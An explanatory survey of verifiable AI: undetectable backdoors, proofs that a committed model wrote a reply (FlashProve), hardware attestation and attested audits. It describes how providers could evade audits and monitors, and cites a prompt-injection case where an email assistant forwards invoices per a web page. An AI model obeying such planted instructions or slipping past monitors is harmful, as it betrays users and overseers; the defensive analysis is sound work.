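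Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, for two simple kinds of model, no efficient method can tell a model with a backdoor from a clean one, even if the investigator also has the weights and the training data. The proof assumes that certain mathematical problems are hard. For models called random Fourier features, these are problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). For networks with a single hidden layer of randomly chosen neurons, the problem is finding a group of mutually connected points hidden in a large random graph. The proof does not cover today's language models.

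An auditor who receives only answers and zero-knowledge proofs of a score is in the same position as the first investigator, since the proofs reveal nothing else about the weights. The more general result therefore applies, and no amount of fresh sampling will help, because random cases almost never contain the trigger and the backdoored model gets the same score as the original.

A robustness certificate can do more. If it is valid, no change smaller than ε can alter the decision on that input, whether or not somebody planted a backdoor. But the result about visible weights limits how often an efficient method can find such certificates. In a model with a backdoor, every input has a close neighbour that gets a different output, so no certificate can be valid for a region large enough to include the backdoor's changes. The theorem rules out any efficient way to distinguish clean models of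 the two simple kinds from backdoored ones. An efficient method that never issues a false certificate for such regions must therefore reject nearly all clean models of these kinds too. PANDA's success on digit networks doesn't contradict this, since those are a different kind of model.

Another approach is to verify the training, but the proof must also cover where the algorithm's random numbers came from. In the constructions for visible weights, the dishonest firm runs the correct algorithm on the correct data and tampers only with these numbers. To prevent this, the client could supply the numbers, for example, or several parties could generate them together. According to later work by Luck and colleagues, even correct training with good random numbers isn't enough if the company can choose the data.

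Goldwasser and colleagues also consider ways to disable a backdoor without finding it. The client could train the model a little further, but they show that some backdoors survive this. Adding random noise to each input can work if the client knows roughly how large a change to the input triggers the backdoor. But a firm that expects the noise can design its backdoor to withstand it, and enough noise to be safe might make the model useless.

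### Why harmlessness has no agreed formula

Each property above has a formula because people can settle something in advance: the correct answers for accuracy, a distance between inputs for robustness, the groups for fairness. For a language model, the corresponding statement would be something like this:

for every prompt *x*, Harm(*x*, *M*(*x*)) = no

Harm is difficult to build into a proof circuit because somebody would have to write a function that takes any prompt and any reply and determines whether the reply is harmful. The same reply can be harmful or harmless depending on who reads it, and the function receives only the text. For example, the lethal dose of a common painkiller is safety information for a parent but could also help someone plan a murder. Harm can also build up over several conversations, each of which looks innocent. People also disagree about what counts as harmful,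 for example about how frankly a model should discuss drugs or religion.

A model that refused every request would satisfy the formula. Zhang and colleagues similarly point out that only a trivial model, such as one that approves everybody, can be fair on every possible input. A sensible formula would therefore also require the model to be useful, and specify how much usefulness to give up for a given gain in safety.

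Distance doesn't help much with text either. "Which cleaning products are safe to mix?" and "Which cleaning products are unsafe to mix?" differ by two letters but have opposite correct answers, so a certificate that small changes never alter the reply would show that the model gets one of them wrong.

In practice, a company could replace Harm with a classifier, a second model trained to flag harmful text. Because a classifier is an ordinary computation, a proof can cover it, but the proof would show only what the classifier flagged. The classifier may also have errors and backdoors of its own. South and colleagues suggest that proofs like theirs could include the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, but they warn that a proven evaluation is "only as useful as the evaluation itself".

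Suppose an auditor draws 10,000 fresh prompts after the company has committed to its model, and the classifier flags none of the replies. The auditor can be 99% confident that the true rate of flagged replies is below about one in 2,200. For a service with 100 million requests a day, that would still allow up to about 46,000 flagged replies daily. The rate also applies only to prompts like the auditor's. People who want harmful replies keep trying prompts until one works, and the certificate puts no limit on how soon they will succeed.

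## FlashProve: proving which model wrote a reply

The last step of the commit, certify and serve chain links an audit certificate to a customer's answer with a proof that the certified model gives that answer. For language models, producing this proof used to be far too slow, even for the tiny model that South and colleagues tested.

On November 2, 2026, Anthropic presented FlashProve, a prototype that makes such proofs for a model with 400 billion weights. Pogorelec reports that the company's Frontier Red Team built it with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare and published the code. FlashProve is the strongest cryptographic link so far between a committed model and the text that users receive. Anthropic calls the work "intermediate progress" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*).

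Anthropic is concerned about routing services, which pass requests on to other companies' models and could secretly use a cheaper one. It is also concerned about attackers who break into a server and alter the reply before it reaches the user. In *zkGPT*, which describes an earlier system, Qu, Sun and colleagues worry that the provider itself may serve a smaller model to cut costs. In all these cases, the reply may still read well.

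### From the commitment to the client's check

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, here called the window, and gives every token in its vocabulary a score for how well it would come next. Under greedy decoding, the server picks the token with the highest score, adds it to the window and repeats. If *M* is the secret model, *x* the window and *t* the next token, FlashProve's basic statement is:

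Commit(*M*; *r*) = *c*  and  *t* is the token that *M* scores highest after *x*

The provider makes the commitment once per model. It first encodes the weights with a Reed–Solomon code, which treats them as points on a polynomial and adds more points from the same polynomial. Two different sets of weights produce lists that differ in a large share of places, so a modest number of random checks will catch a substitution. The provider then hashes the list in a Merkle tree, combining neighbouring entries and then neighbouring hashes until one hash remains at the top. To reveal one entry out of a billion, the provider sends it with about 30 hashes, and the verifier recomputes the path to the top.

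Each spot check reveals some numbers, so the provider has to mix in random ones beforehand. Suppose a weight is 3. The provider picks a random *r* and stores points on the line 3 + *rX*, using arithmetic that wraps around at a prime. Someone who sees the point at *X* = 1 learns 3 + *r*, which could be anything. Someone who also sees the point at *X* = 2 learns 3 + 2*r*, and can recover the weight by doubling the first value and subtracting the second. More random numbers allow more spot checks, but only up to a limit. According to *Sable*, a FlashProve commitment can serve at most 688,127 batches of requests, or about 16 million requests in batches of 24.

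The user then sends a prompt and receives a reply without waiting for any cryptography. The provider only has to store the tokens.

FlashProve proves requests in batches after the model has written its replies, as Razzaq (2026) explains in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*. This saves time because a model has to write a reply one token at a time, but a GPU can process all the positions in a finished reply together, as it does when it reads a prompt. The prover runs the committed model over the stored tokens and proves that the computation was correct. It loads the weights onto the GPU one layer at a time, so a single 80 GB GPU is enough even for a model too large to fit in its memory.

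To check replies, the client downloads the 6.5 MB commitment once, then one proof for each request. The verifier runs on an ordinary processor and does not need the weights. The method relies on hash functions instead of elliptic curves, so a quantum computer should not be able to forge these proofs, although it could forge Google's.

An accepted proof is about the model committed to in *c*, but *c* alone doesn't show which model that is. *Sable* works with open models and uses a plain hash, which anyone can recompute from the published weights. A FlashProve commitment contains secret random numbers, so outsiders can't recompute it. They need either an audit certificate for the same *c* or for the provider to open the commitment, which would be harmless if the weights are public. Clients should also compare commitments with one another, because a provider could give auditors one *c* and customers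 another.

The problem recurs whenever a commitment runs out. A service that proved 100 million replies a day would need a new commitment about every four hours, and someone would have to show that each one binds the service to the same weights as the last.

### The test on Llama 4 Maverick

Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta. Maverick is a "mixture of experts" model, which means it contains many alternative blocks of weights and each token passes through only a few of them. Computing each token uses about 17 billion of the model's 400 billion weights, and the prover's work depends mainly on those 17 billion.

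On one H100, a common data-centre GPU, FlashProve took a little under four minutes to prove a batch of 24 requests of 1,024 tokens each, or about 110 tokens per second. With a single request, it proved only 17 tokens per second. Each proof is 18.78 MB and takes about 21 seconds to check on one processor thread, or 17 seconds on 24 threads. The commitment took about 39 minutes.

To measure the overhead, Anthropic ran the same model on eight H100s with vLLM, a standard program for serving language models. Proving took about 72 times as much GPU time as serving, and about 94 times at the heaviest load tested. A provider that proved every reply would need at least 72 extra GPUs for each one it uses now. If it proved only one reply in a thousand, it would need about 7% to 9% more GPUs.

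FlashProve is still a large improvement. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* described zero-knowledge checking of language models as thousands of times slower than running them. Constantin reports that the only earlier proof for Maverick took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. FlashProve is more than 5,000 times faster per token, although the hardware may have differed.

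Earlier systems also handled much smaller models. The University of Waterloo's *Zero-knowledge Deep Learning* describes zkLLM as the first working system for language models with up to 13 billion weights. The times below leave out the one-time commitment.

| System | Model | Tokens | Hardware | Time to prove | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (University of Waterloo) | Llama 2, 13 billion weights | 2,048 | A100 GPU | 13 min 23 s | Yes |
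| zkGPT (Qu and colleagues) | GPT-2, 124 million weights | Not stated | 16-core processor | 22 s | Yes |
| FlashProve (Anthropic) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | 24 × 1,024 | H100 GPU | 3 min 43 s | Yes |
| *Sable* | Qwen2.5, 32 billion weights | 4,096 | RTX PRO 6000 GPU | 1 min 33 s | No |

*Sable* compares the systems by dividing each system's time by the number of tokens and the number of weights each token uses. On this measure, FlashProve takes about a fiftieth of zkLLM's time, partly because it ran on a newer GPU.

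FlashProve has a commercial competitor, the start-up Attestable, which in August 2026 reported 53 tokens per second on a single H100 for a model with 31 billion weights and windows of up to 16,000 tokens. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that these were early results and that the company had not published its code.

### How much of a reply a proof covers

The speed of 110 tokens per second counts every token the prover processes, including the prompt. *Sable* points out that, by default, a FlashProve proof checks only the one token that follows the window. Each proof takes about nine seconds of GPU time in a full batch, so checking a 200-token reply one token at a time would take about half an hour.

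One token is also weak evidence of which model wrote the rest of the reply. The committed model in the test was a modified copy of Maverick. A third party had compressed the weights to four bits each, and FlashProve then replaced all decimal arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic. On two sets of test text, this version and the 16-bit model ranked different tokens first at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions. A provider that secretly served another close relative of the committed model, with a similar rate of disagreement, would pass a one-token check more than nine times out of ten.

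A strict check of the whole reply would catch such a substitute, but it would also reject an honest provider that served the 16-bit model. If the two versions disagreed independently at 6.8% of positions, they would match at every position in only about one of every 1,100 100-token replies.

FlashProve has an optional rule that checks every token of a stored reply against a looser standard than "highest score". The number of replies that could pass depends on the exact standard. For example, if a rule accepted either of the two highest-scoring tokens at each position, 2¹⁰⁰ different replies of 100 tokens would pass, and a dishonest provider could choose among them.

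The difficulty comes from the way GPUs normally calculate. They round after each operation, so the order of the operations affects the result. Suppose a machine keeps four digits and adds 1,000, 0.4 and 0.4. Adding from left to right gives 1,000, because the machine rounds away each 0.4. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1,000.8, which it rounds to 1,001. On a real server, the order can depend on how many requests the GPU is handling at once. A tiny difference in a score can change which token scores highest, and every token after it in the reply depends on that token.

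*Sable* avoids this by requiring the provider to serve the whole-number model itself. Its proofs can then cover every token of the reply, the decision to stop, and random sampling, which many services use instead of greedy decoding to make replies more varied. The client supplies the number that determines the random choices, so the provider can't generate a reply many times and send the one it prefers.

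Exactness reduces quality and speed. For Qwen2.5, the whole-number model had the same top token as the original at 86.3% of positions and was somewhat worse at predicting text. Two newer Qwen models lost at most 1.7 percentage points on two standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic. With 32 requests at a time, the whole-number version of Qwen2.5 generated 79% as many tokens per second as a common 8-bit version. Many customers might accept these losses for a stronger guarantee, but the provider would have to change how it serves everyone, including those who never ask for a proof.

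FlashProve doesn't check sampling or whether a reply is complete. If the model wrote "Take two tablets, but never with alcohol" and the server sent only "Take two tablets", the shortened reply would still verify. FlashProve also limits the prompt and reply together to 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 English words. That is enough for a short question, but not for an assistant that reads long documents or works on a large program. Longer windows require disproportionately more work because the model compares each token with all earlier ones. At 16,000 tokens, those comparisons make up about half of the work in *Sable*.

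Song designed *FlashProve-Next* to remove several of these limits. It leaves the provider's usual arithmetic and random sampling unchanged and keeps hidden prompts secret. But its main test used a model with only 0.6 billion weights and took 450 seconds of GPU time. Song has also not yet completed the argument that this version is zero-knowledge.

Until proving every reply is practical, customers can use the random challenges described earlier. One H100 can generate proofs for 300 challenged replies in about 46 minutes. The provider must not know in advance which replies will be challenged, and each proof must cover the whole reply strictly enough to detect a difference. The default one-token check could easily miss an altered reply.

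### A verifier checked in Lean

Claude, Anthropic's model, helped build FlashProve. Constantin reports that because Claude's choices can be hard to audit, the team wrote machine-checked proofs in Lean of the protocol's main security guarantees: completeness, soundness and zero knowledge.

FlashProve has a fast verifier in C++ for everyday use and a slow one in Lean. The team proved that the Lean verifier accepts only statements that the soundness theorem covers. The two verifiers agreed on every test proof.

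The Lean verifier's soundness proof should rule out the incomplete hashing that let Sheoran and Wik forge proofs in six other systems. That mistake would make the soundness theorem false, so Lean would not accept a proof of it.

Anthropic acknowledges that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code are separate versions of the same system and, as Pogorelec notes, does not promise that all three match. Somebody has to compare the Lean statements with what the system is supposed to do, and the team has published an interactive tool to help. If the Lean definition of the model left out a layer, for example, all the theorems could still be true, but they would describe a model that nobody serves. Lean can't find such a mistake, just as the proof about the payment program could not reveal the negative amounts.

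The verifiers' agreement on test proofs also doesn't rule out a fault in the C++ program that only a carefully forged proof would trigger, because the tests are unlikely to include that forgery. For an important reply, such as one in a legal dispute, a client can run the Lean verifier too.

Nobody has formally verified the prover. This is mainly a problem for the provider. Soundness holds even if the prover cheats, so a bug in the prover's code can't make a false statement acceptable. But the zero-knowledge theorem assumes that the prover follows the protocol. If a bug made it reuse random numbers, its proofs could leak weights, much as a second point reveals the line in the earlier example. The proofs would still verify, so clients wouldn't notice the bug.

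### A correct output from an unknown process

FlashProve ties together the input, the output and the commitment. As the two-weight example showed, this proves what the committed model would answer. News reports overstated this by describing it as proof of which model "really answered".

In that example, the company answered with other weights to deceive. With FlashProve, even an honest provider answers on one machine and makes the proof later, possibly on another machine and with different arithmetic, so a client can't treat the separation between answering and proving as a sign of cheating.

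The phrase "the model that answered" can be ambiguous. Many providers speed up their service by having a small model draft several tokens, which the large model then accepts or corrects. With greedy decoding and exact arithmetic, the final text is the same as if the large model had generated it alone, so a proof for the large model is valid and not misleading, even though the small model drafted most of the words.

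Hollow-LLM, a study from July 2026, found that a valid proof also doesn't guarantee that the provider did the declared amount of computation. For example, a provider could take a small model, pad it with zeros until it has 400 billion weights, and commit to the result. Multiplying by zero contributes nothing, so the provider can answer by running only the small model. The proof hides the weights, so someone checking it can't see the zeros. Song's argument that a provider saves nothing by reconstructing the computation afterwards therefore assumes that the committed model is really as large as advertised.

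A commitment also does not limit what else the provider runs. The provider could run a thousand copies of the committed model, or a version without safety training for selected customers, and it would need no proof for any of them.

The proof also doesn't cover the software around the model. When an assistant searches the web, the search results become part of the window, whether genuine or forged. Many companies use a monitor to block dangerous replies. If the monitor is a model, the company could commit to it and prove that it would have approved a given reply. But this wouldn't show that the monitor was switched on, or that it examined the replies for which nobody requested a proof.

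### When a correct output is enough

None of this may matter to a routing service's customer who only wants a certain model's answer, as long as the proof covers the whole reply. If the service reused an old answer to the same question, the customer loses nothing, because a model using greedy decoding would have written the same text again. It may also not matter to someone who wants to show later that a particular model produced a document.

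The proofs can also help outside evaluators. If the replies in the evaluators' test and the replies to customers both come with proofs under the same *c*, the customers are getting answers from the model that the evaluators tested. The test results still may not apply if the customers' requests include a different system prompt, since the window is then different.

Anthropic suggests that AI companies could use these proofs to detect tampering with their servers. The proof can come from another machine, so if an attacker changes a token on the server, a clean machine with the committed weights will normally be unable to prove the altered reply. Since the company has the weights, it could find the change with far less computation by running the model again and comparing the replies. A proof is more useful when the person checking must not have the weights. Neither method would detect an attacker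 who copies users' conversations without changing the replies.

A proof about the output is enough when the only possible harm is a wrong output. But a patient who describes an illness to an assistant may care more about whether the server keeps the conversation than about which model replied, and no proof about the reply can show whether the conversation was kept.

According to Razzaq, Anthropic hopes that proofs could help regulators confirm that certain hardware serves only approved models, or that it is answering requests at all, which would help to enforce limits on the pace of AI development. A proof can show that an approved model would have given a particular reply. But a company could use a tenth of its chips to answer customers and the rest to train a new model, and its proofs would still be valid. Regulators would also need a complete record of what the chips did, which is a problem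 for proofs of training.

The gap is widest for assistants that take actions. Suppose an assistant manages a company's email, and the provider can prove every instruction the model wrote. An auditor could compare these instructions with the mail server's records and investigate any message that no instruction explains. This check is useful, but it needs a log that the provider does not control, and it works only after the message has been sent. To know beforehand which program has access to the mailbox, the company needs evidence about the machine, such as a report signed by its chip.

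## Hardware attestation: showing what software a machine loaded

Remote attestation is the main source of evidence about the machine itself. A chip records what software the machine loads and signs a report of it. The user checks the signature against a key that the chip's manufacturer has certified. The method needs no zero-knowledge proof. It can link an audited program to a machine that is running now, but the user has to trust the chip.

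### From loading to a signed report

Suppose a provider runs an email assistant in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a physical server with others. The server's operator can normally read and change everything in the virtual machine. Processors with Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP can protect it by encrypting its memory and keeping the operator's software out. Engineers call this protected area a trusted execution environment.

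To record what the virtual machine loads, the chip keeps a register *R* that starts at zero. Before each component runs, the machine updates the register with a hash function H:

new *R* = H(old *R*, next component)

If the virtual machine loads its firmware, an operating system and the program that serves the model, the register takes three values in turn:

*R₁* = H(0, firmware)
*R₂* = H(*R₁*, operating system)
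*R₃* = H(*R₂*, serving program)

Software can extend the register but cannot set it to a value of its choice. If the operating system were malicious, *R₂* would already be different before its first instruction ran. The system could then load more components, but it could not feasibly find any that bring the register back to the expected *R₃*. The final value therefore determines which components loaded and in what order.

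The weights and the system prompt are often separate files that the serving program opens later. Intel's chips have one register for the virtual machine's initial image and four more that can be extended afterwards, so the serving program can add the hashes of these files to those four. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) reports that AMD's chips measure only the launch. On AMD's chips, the serving program could contain the expected hash of the weights and refuse to load any other weights.

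When a user connects, the user's software sends a fresh random number, and the chip includes it in the report it signs. The literature review *Remote Attestation* (2021) explains that without this number, an attacker could collect a report while the right software was loaded, replace the software, and send the old report to everyone who asked.

A fresh report still doesn't show where the user's messages go. The software in the virtual machine therefore creates a new pair of keys, keeps the private key in protected memory, and hands the public key *K* to the chip. Intel's report has a 64-byte field for such data, which is enough for a hash of *n* and *K*:

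report = Sign(*R*, H(*n*, *K*))

The user's software checks that the manufacturer certified the signing key, that *R* has the expected value, and that the hash matches both the *n* it sent and the *K* the connection uses. If all three checks pass, only the measured software can decrypt the user's messages, and any reply over the same connection came from that software.

A large model also needs a GPU, which the processor's protection does not cover. Nvidia's H100 and B200 have a protected mode and their own signing keys. The measured software can request a report from the GPU, check it, and send the weights and prompts over an encrypted link only if the report passes. The user can rely on this check because the code that performs it is part of *R*.

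Somebody also has to know what *R* should be. Anyone can calculate it by building the program if the source code is public, but outsiders can't do this if part of the code is secret. Rezabek and colleagues mention that protected virtual machines on Microsoft's cloud once depended on a closed-source component, which users could not compare with any published code.

### Why the session key has to be new

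An attacker can copy conversations while the service appears to work normally. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who steals the credentials that identify a provider's website and redirects users to another computer. That computer decrypts each request, forwards it to the real service and returns the genuine answer, so a proof of inference for the answer would still verify.

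Many existing systems put a long-lived key in the report, often the same key that identifies the website. Anyone who steals that key can make any computer look like the measured one. TLSLatch, built by Gu and colleagues, instead ties the report to the one-time value that the server contributes to each connection's encryption key. The user's computer holds back outgoing data until it has verified the report. Providers don't have to change their applications. In tests, small requests took less than half as long as with a system that encrypts the traffic twice.

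### A fresh signature on an old measurement

The random number shows that the signature is recent, but not that the measurement is. If the virtual machine started in March and a user connects in June, the chip signs a measurement that it calculated in March. An attacker may have taken over the serving program in between, for example by exploiting a memory error. Such an attack doesn't load a new component, so *R* stays the same.

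Some small devices avoid this delay by hashing their program memory again for every report, but the hashes don't show what ran between reports. Security researchers call this the time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) problem. *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (De Oliveira Nunes, Jakkamsetti and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of sensors that measure a city's electricity use. Malware could falsify the readings all month and reinstall the correct program just before the monthly check. Unscheduled checks don't help, because the malware can detect the request and erase itself.

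Their defence, RATA, adds a small hardware component that records when the program memory last changed. The signed report includes this record, which software cannot alter. If malware put the correct program back on 31 March, the report gives 31 March as the date of the last change, so the electricity company knows not to trust the earlier readings. A second version works without a clock but has to authenticate each request for a report. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues formally verified both versions. RATA also makes reports faster to produce, because the device no longer has to hash its whole program every time.

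RATA is designed for processors with about 64 kilobytes of addressable memory, where all code runs from one fixed region. An AI server has millions of times as much memory and runs many programs that load and unload code. RATA also doesn't detect attacks that misuse a program without changing it.

### When the hash stays the same and the behaviour changes

An AI assistant's behavior can change even when nobody has attacked its program. Suppose the email assistant reads a web page that contains the instruction "forward all invoices to this address", and the model follows it. Every measured file is still intact, and *R* still has the expected value. The provider can include the system prompt in *R*, but memories and fetched pages arrive after the measurement.

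The serving program could add a hash of each new text to one of the extendable registers. The provider could not then change the record of what the model had read. An auditor who received the texts could check them against the register, but someone would still have to read them to find the harmful one.

Attestation is more useful for the parts of an assistant that stay fixed. If the serving program passes every action through a monitor, such as the payment limit discussed earlier, the monitor's code is part of *R*. The report then shows that the machine loaded the monitor along with the model. The user still has to read or verify the code to know that no action can bypass the monitor.

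### Which machine signed the report

A manufacturer's certificate shows that a key belongs to some genuine chip, but not which machine contains that chip. *Bootstrapping Trust in a "Trusted" Platform* (Bryan Parno, 2008) describes an attack that exploits this, called a cuckoo attack. Malware on a user's computer forwards the request for a report to a machine the attacker owns. That machine has a genuine chip and has loaded the right software, so its report is valid, but it describes the wrong computer.

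Putting an encryption key in the report doesn't solve the problem. Only the attacker's machine could then decrypt the user's messages, but the attacker could still read them, because the chips Parno considered were built to resist attacks by software, not by someone with physical access to the chip. Disconnecting the user's computer from the network doesn't help either, because an attacker can extract the key from a chip they own and give it to the malware in advance. The user also can't detect a distant chip by its slow response, because light could circle the Earth about four times in the time an average chip of the period took to produce one signature.

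Parno considered several remedies, including a special port that connects directly to the chip and a barcode on the computer's case that encodes its identity. Both work only if the user is at the machine. Cloud users are elsewhere, and they usually don't care which server replies, as long as nobody has tampered with it.

In 2025, researchers showed that people with physical access to a server could defeat Intel's and AMD's hardware protections with equipment costing less than $1,000. Both companies replied that their chips are not designed to protect against such attacks. Some of the attacks extracted the keys that sign attestation reports. Anyone with such a key can sign a report for software that no protected machine has loaded.

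Several groups are therefore trying to prove where a machine is, or at least who looks after it. Rezabek and colleagues combine the processor's report with one from a second security chip, which the cloud provider certifies. Both reports cover the virtual machine's startup, and the verifier checks that their measurements match and that they come from the same physical machine. An attacker who runs a genuine processor at home would also need a matching report from a machine in the provider's data centre. The researchers built a prototype on Google's cloud with Intel processors.

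This method relies on the cloud provider to keep attackers away from its servers. Rezabek and colleagues argue that a provider has more to lose from a damaged reputation than it could gain from an attack. This is plausible when a small AI company rents its servers. The argument is weaker when the AI company owns the data centre, because the user is then relying on the company they want to check to vouch for the hardware.

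*TEE Anchor* (2026) lets an organisation endorse its own machines, and considers an attacker who presents the organisation's public certificates with a report from a different machine. It assumes nobody can tamper with the organisation's hardware. *PRA-TLS* (2026) addresses a related problem, in which the software that answers the user and the software that produces the report run on different machines. Each program derives a key from the chip it runs on. The reporting software encrypts a random number with its key, and the answering software can decrypt it only if both run on the same chip. Successful decryption shows that the two programs share a machine, but not where that machine is.

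Chip makers and cloud companies are working on the location problem too. According to Flashbots' *Mind the Gap*, Intel has announced a "Platform Ownership Endorsement" to address physical attacks. zkVerify (2025), a company in an alliance called Proof of Cloud, describes a public registry of machines that several members check, sometimes by visiting the data centre. Like a measurement at startup, such an inspection shows only what was true when it was made.

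### Reporting on the execution itself

A takeover of the running program leaves *R* unchanged but usually alters the order in which the program executes its instructions. Control-flow attestation reports that order. Abera, Asokan and colleagues (2016), in *C-FLAT*, introduced a version that divides a program into numbered blocks, each ending where execution can branch. Whenever the program leaves block *N*, a protected part of the processor updates a hash:

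new *h* = H(old *h*, *N*)

Suppose block 1 checks a password, block 2 opens a private file, block 3 shows an error message and block 4 ends the program. The two legitimate paths are 1–2–4 and 1–3–4, and the verifier calculates the hash of each in advance. If an attacker makes the program jump from block 3 to block 2, the resulting hash matches neither. If the attacker changes the stored result of the password check, the program takes the legitimate path 1–2–4, so the hash matches. A verifier who knows that nobody entered the right password can still recognise this as an attack.

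Twenty yes-or-no choices in a row give more than a million possible paths through a program, and a loop adds another path for every possible number of repetitions. C-FLAT therefore hashes each pass through a loop separately and reports how often the program took each path through it.

Abera and colleagues tested C-FLAT on the software of a syringe pump, which has 13,000 instructions. It detected all three of their attacks. One made the pump dispense liquid without a request, and another changed the dose, which showed up as the wrong number of loop repetitions. Reporting added 1.2 seconds to a dose of 0.5 ml, which a pump might deliver over an hour. But C-FLAT misses attacks that change data without affecting the program's path or its loop counts. For example, if a program sends part of its memory over a network, an attacker might change the address it reads from so that it sends a secret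 key while following the same path.

The verifier in C-FLAT needs a copy of the program and learns which path the program took. *ZEKRA* (2023) hides both from the verifier with a zero-knowledge proof. The device records the path and signs a hash of it. A more powerful computer, which the verifier doesn't have to trust, then proves that the hashed path uses only permitted transitions and that every function returns to the place that called it. The device still needs protected hardware to record the path, because the proof cannot show that the recording is genuine.

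In *Convincing Without Revealing*, Debes (2022) reports that a proof for a path of up to 1,200 transitions, in a program of up to 1,000 blocks, took about 11 seconds to produce on a desktop computer and two milliseconds to check. To keep paths this short, ZEKRA removes consecutive repetitions of a loop, which reduced 3,090 transitions to 24 in one test program. As a result, ZEKRA would not detect the attack that changed the syringe pump's dose. Debes suggests extending the proof with limits on the number of repetitions.

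Armanuzzaman, Kirda and Zhao (2025) note in *ENOLA* that existing methods produce so much data that they work only for small programs. One processor core can complete a path of a billion transitions in seconds, but proving that path at ZEKRA's speed would take over three months unless most of it were repetition. C-FLAT was also built for single-threaded programs, whereas a language model runs on thousands of GPU threads at once.

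Even if these methods became fast enough, they would reveal little about a language model. The model performs nearly the same sequence of multiplications whether its reply is helpful or dangerous, and mainly the numbers differ. A malicious instruction on a web page changes those numbers but barely changes the execution path, like the attacks that C-FLAT misses. Control-flow attestation is better suited to a small program that runs alongside the model, such as one that enforces a payment limit, because an unexpected path there would be a clear sign of an attack.

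### An audit inside protected hardware

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use load-time attestation for the same commit, certify and serve chain that other researchers build from zero-knowledge proofs. The steps are:

1. The AI company and the auditor each check a report from a protected machine. The company then sends its encrypted model, and the auditor sends its encrypted test data and code.
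2. The machine runs the audit and signs the result together with hashes of the model, the data and the code. A public log stores this record.
3. A protected machine that serves customers loads the model and stops if its hash differs from the one in the log. Each reply comes with a signed statement that links the prompt, the reply, the model and its audit score.

Neither the company nor the auditor sees the other's secrets. This prevents the attack described by Luck and colleagues, in which a company builds a model to suit the audit data, as long as the company has never seen the data. The auditor can also reuse the data for the next version of the model. Schnabl and colleagues ran their tests on public benchmarks, which a company could train on beforehand.

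Their prototype ran a version of Llama 3.1 with eight billion weights on Amazon's protected machines, which had no GPU. They had to compress the weights to four bits each to fit them into memory.

| Setup | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | Accuracy on a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected machine, compressed model | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% |
| Ordinary processor, compressed model | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% |
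| GPU, uncompressed model | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% |

Schnabl and colleagues summarise the protected machine's costs as 2.2 times those of an ordinary processor and 21.7 times those of a GPU. In their own figures, however, 21.7 is the ratio between the ordinary processor and the GPU, so the protected machine costs about 48 times as much as the GPU. Most of this difference comes from the lack of a GPU rather than from the protection. They expect that GPUs with a protected mode could reduce the overhead to about five times, but noted in 2025 that this mode did not yet support models spread over several GPUs.

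The compressed model was also noticeably less accurate than the original. The protocol can produce a signed record that the compressed model came from the original, so that a company can audit the compressed model and serve the original. The record does not show that the two models behave alike.

### Attested AI services in 2026

Some services already work this way. Gu and colleagues describe an Alibaba Cloud service that answers requests inside a protected virtual machine. The user's ordinary encrypted connection ends at a gateway, but the prompt has a second layer of encryption that only the protected machine can remove. Apple's Private Cloud Compute runs on Apple's own chips, and Apple publishes information about the software so that outsiders can inspect it.

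By May 2026, the largest providers of language models had not started offering attestation, according to the documents reviewed in *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026). Google and Amazon rented out protected machines but did not offer attestation for the models they served through their standard interfaces. Anthropic and OpenAI did not document any such service. Ansari concludes that the technology exists and that the companies' product decisions are the obstacle.

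Ansari expects attested inference to be ready in roughly two to three years and zero-knowledge proofs of inference in five to ten. The estimate for proofs already looks too long, since Anthropic presented FlashProve two months later. Ansari also rates 20 ways of overseeing AI in use, including attestation, and finds none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the AI system itself. Such a state physically controls its servers and might also control the factory that makes the chips.

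### Attestation and proofs of inference together

The two kinds of evidence depend on different things:

| | Remote attestation | Proof of inference |
|---|---|---|
| What it shows | The software that a machine loaded | The committed model's answer to an input |
| Actions between replies | Covered as far as the loaded software restricts them | Not covered |
| Who can read the prompt | Only the measured software | The provider |
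| What the user must trust | The chip maker's keys, physical security and the measured code | The cryptography and the verifier's code |
| Extra cost for the provider | 2.2 times on an ordinary processor, perhaps 5 times with a GPU (Schnabl and colleagues) | About 72 times the GPU time for each reply proved (FlashProve) |

Attestation is cheaper than proofs for a service that needs evidence about every reply, but the provider has to run the whole service on protected hardware. With proofs, the provider can keep its existing servers and generate proofs only for the replies that customers challenge. Checking an attestation report takes a few signature checks, which a phone can do almost instantly. FlashProve's verifier is much slower, although noze says that proofs from the start-up Attestable take less than a second to check.

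Attestation can also help the patient who wants to know whether a server keeps a conversation. If the measured code is public and reviewers find that it never stores or forwards messages, a valid report is evidence that the conversation stays private. That evidence depends on the chip being secure. If the software kept its encryption keys, someone who breaks the chip can also decrypt past conversations that were recorded in encrypted form. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running an audit on hardware from several manufacturers, so that people can choose which report to believe. But each additional manufacturer increases the risk that the model will leak, because an attacker needs to break only one machine.

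Zero-knowledge proofs can help when the measured program is secret. The value *R* already fixes the program, so it can take the place of the commitment. A company could prove that it knows a program P for which

Measure(P) = *R*  and  S(P) = yes

where Measure is the chain of hashes that the chip calculates and S is the specification. The report shows that a machine loaded the program behind *R*, and the proof shows that this program meets S. Both are about the same P, so nobody has to compare separate commitments. Hashing the weights of a large model inside a proof would take a great deal of computation, and no certificate of safety exists for such a model anyway. For a small monitor that limits what the model can do, both parts are more realistic.

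Proofs of inference can also check the hardware. Suppose the measured software loads only weights that match the commitment *c*, and customers request proofs of randomly chosen replies under the same *c*. An attacker with a stolen signing key could forge a report and serve a cheaper model, but could not prove that the altered replies came from the committed weights. Conversely, a bug that let someone forge proofs would not change what an intact chip measures.

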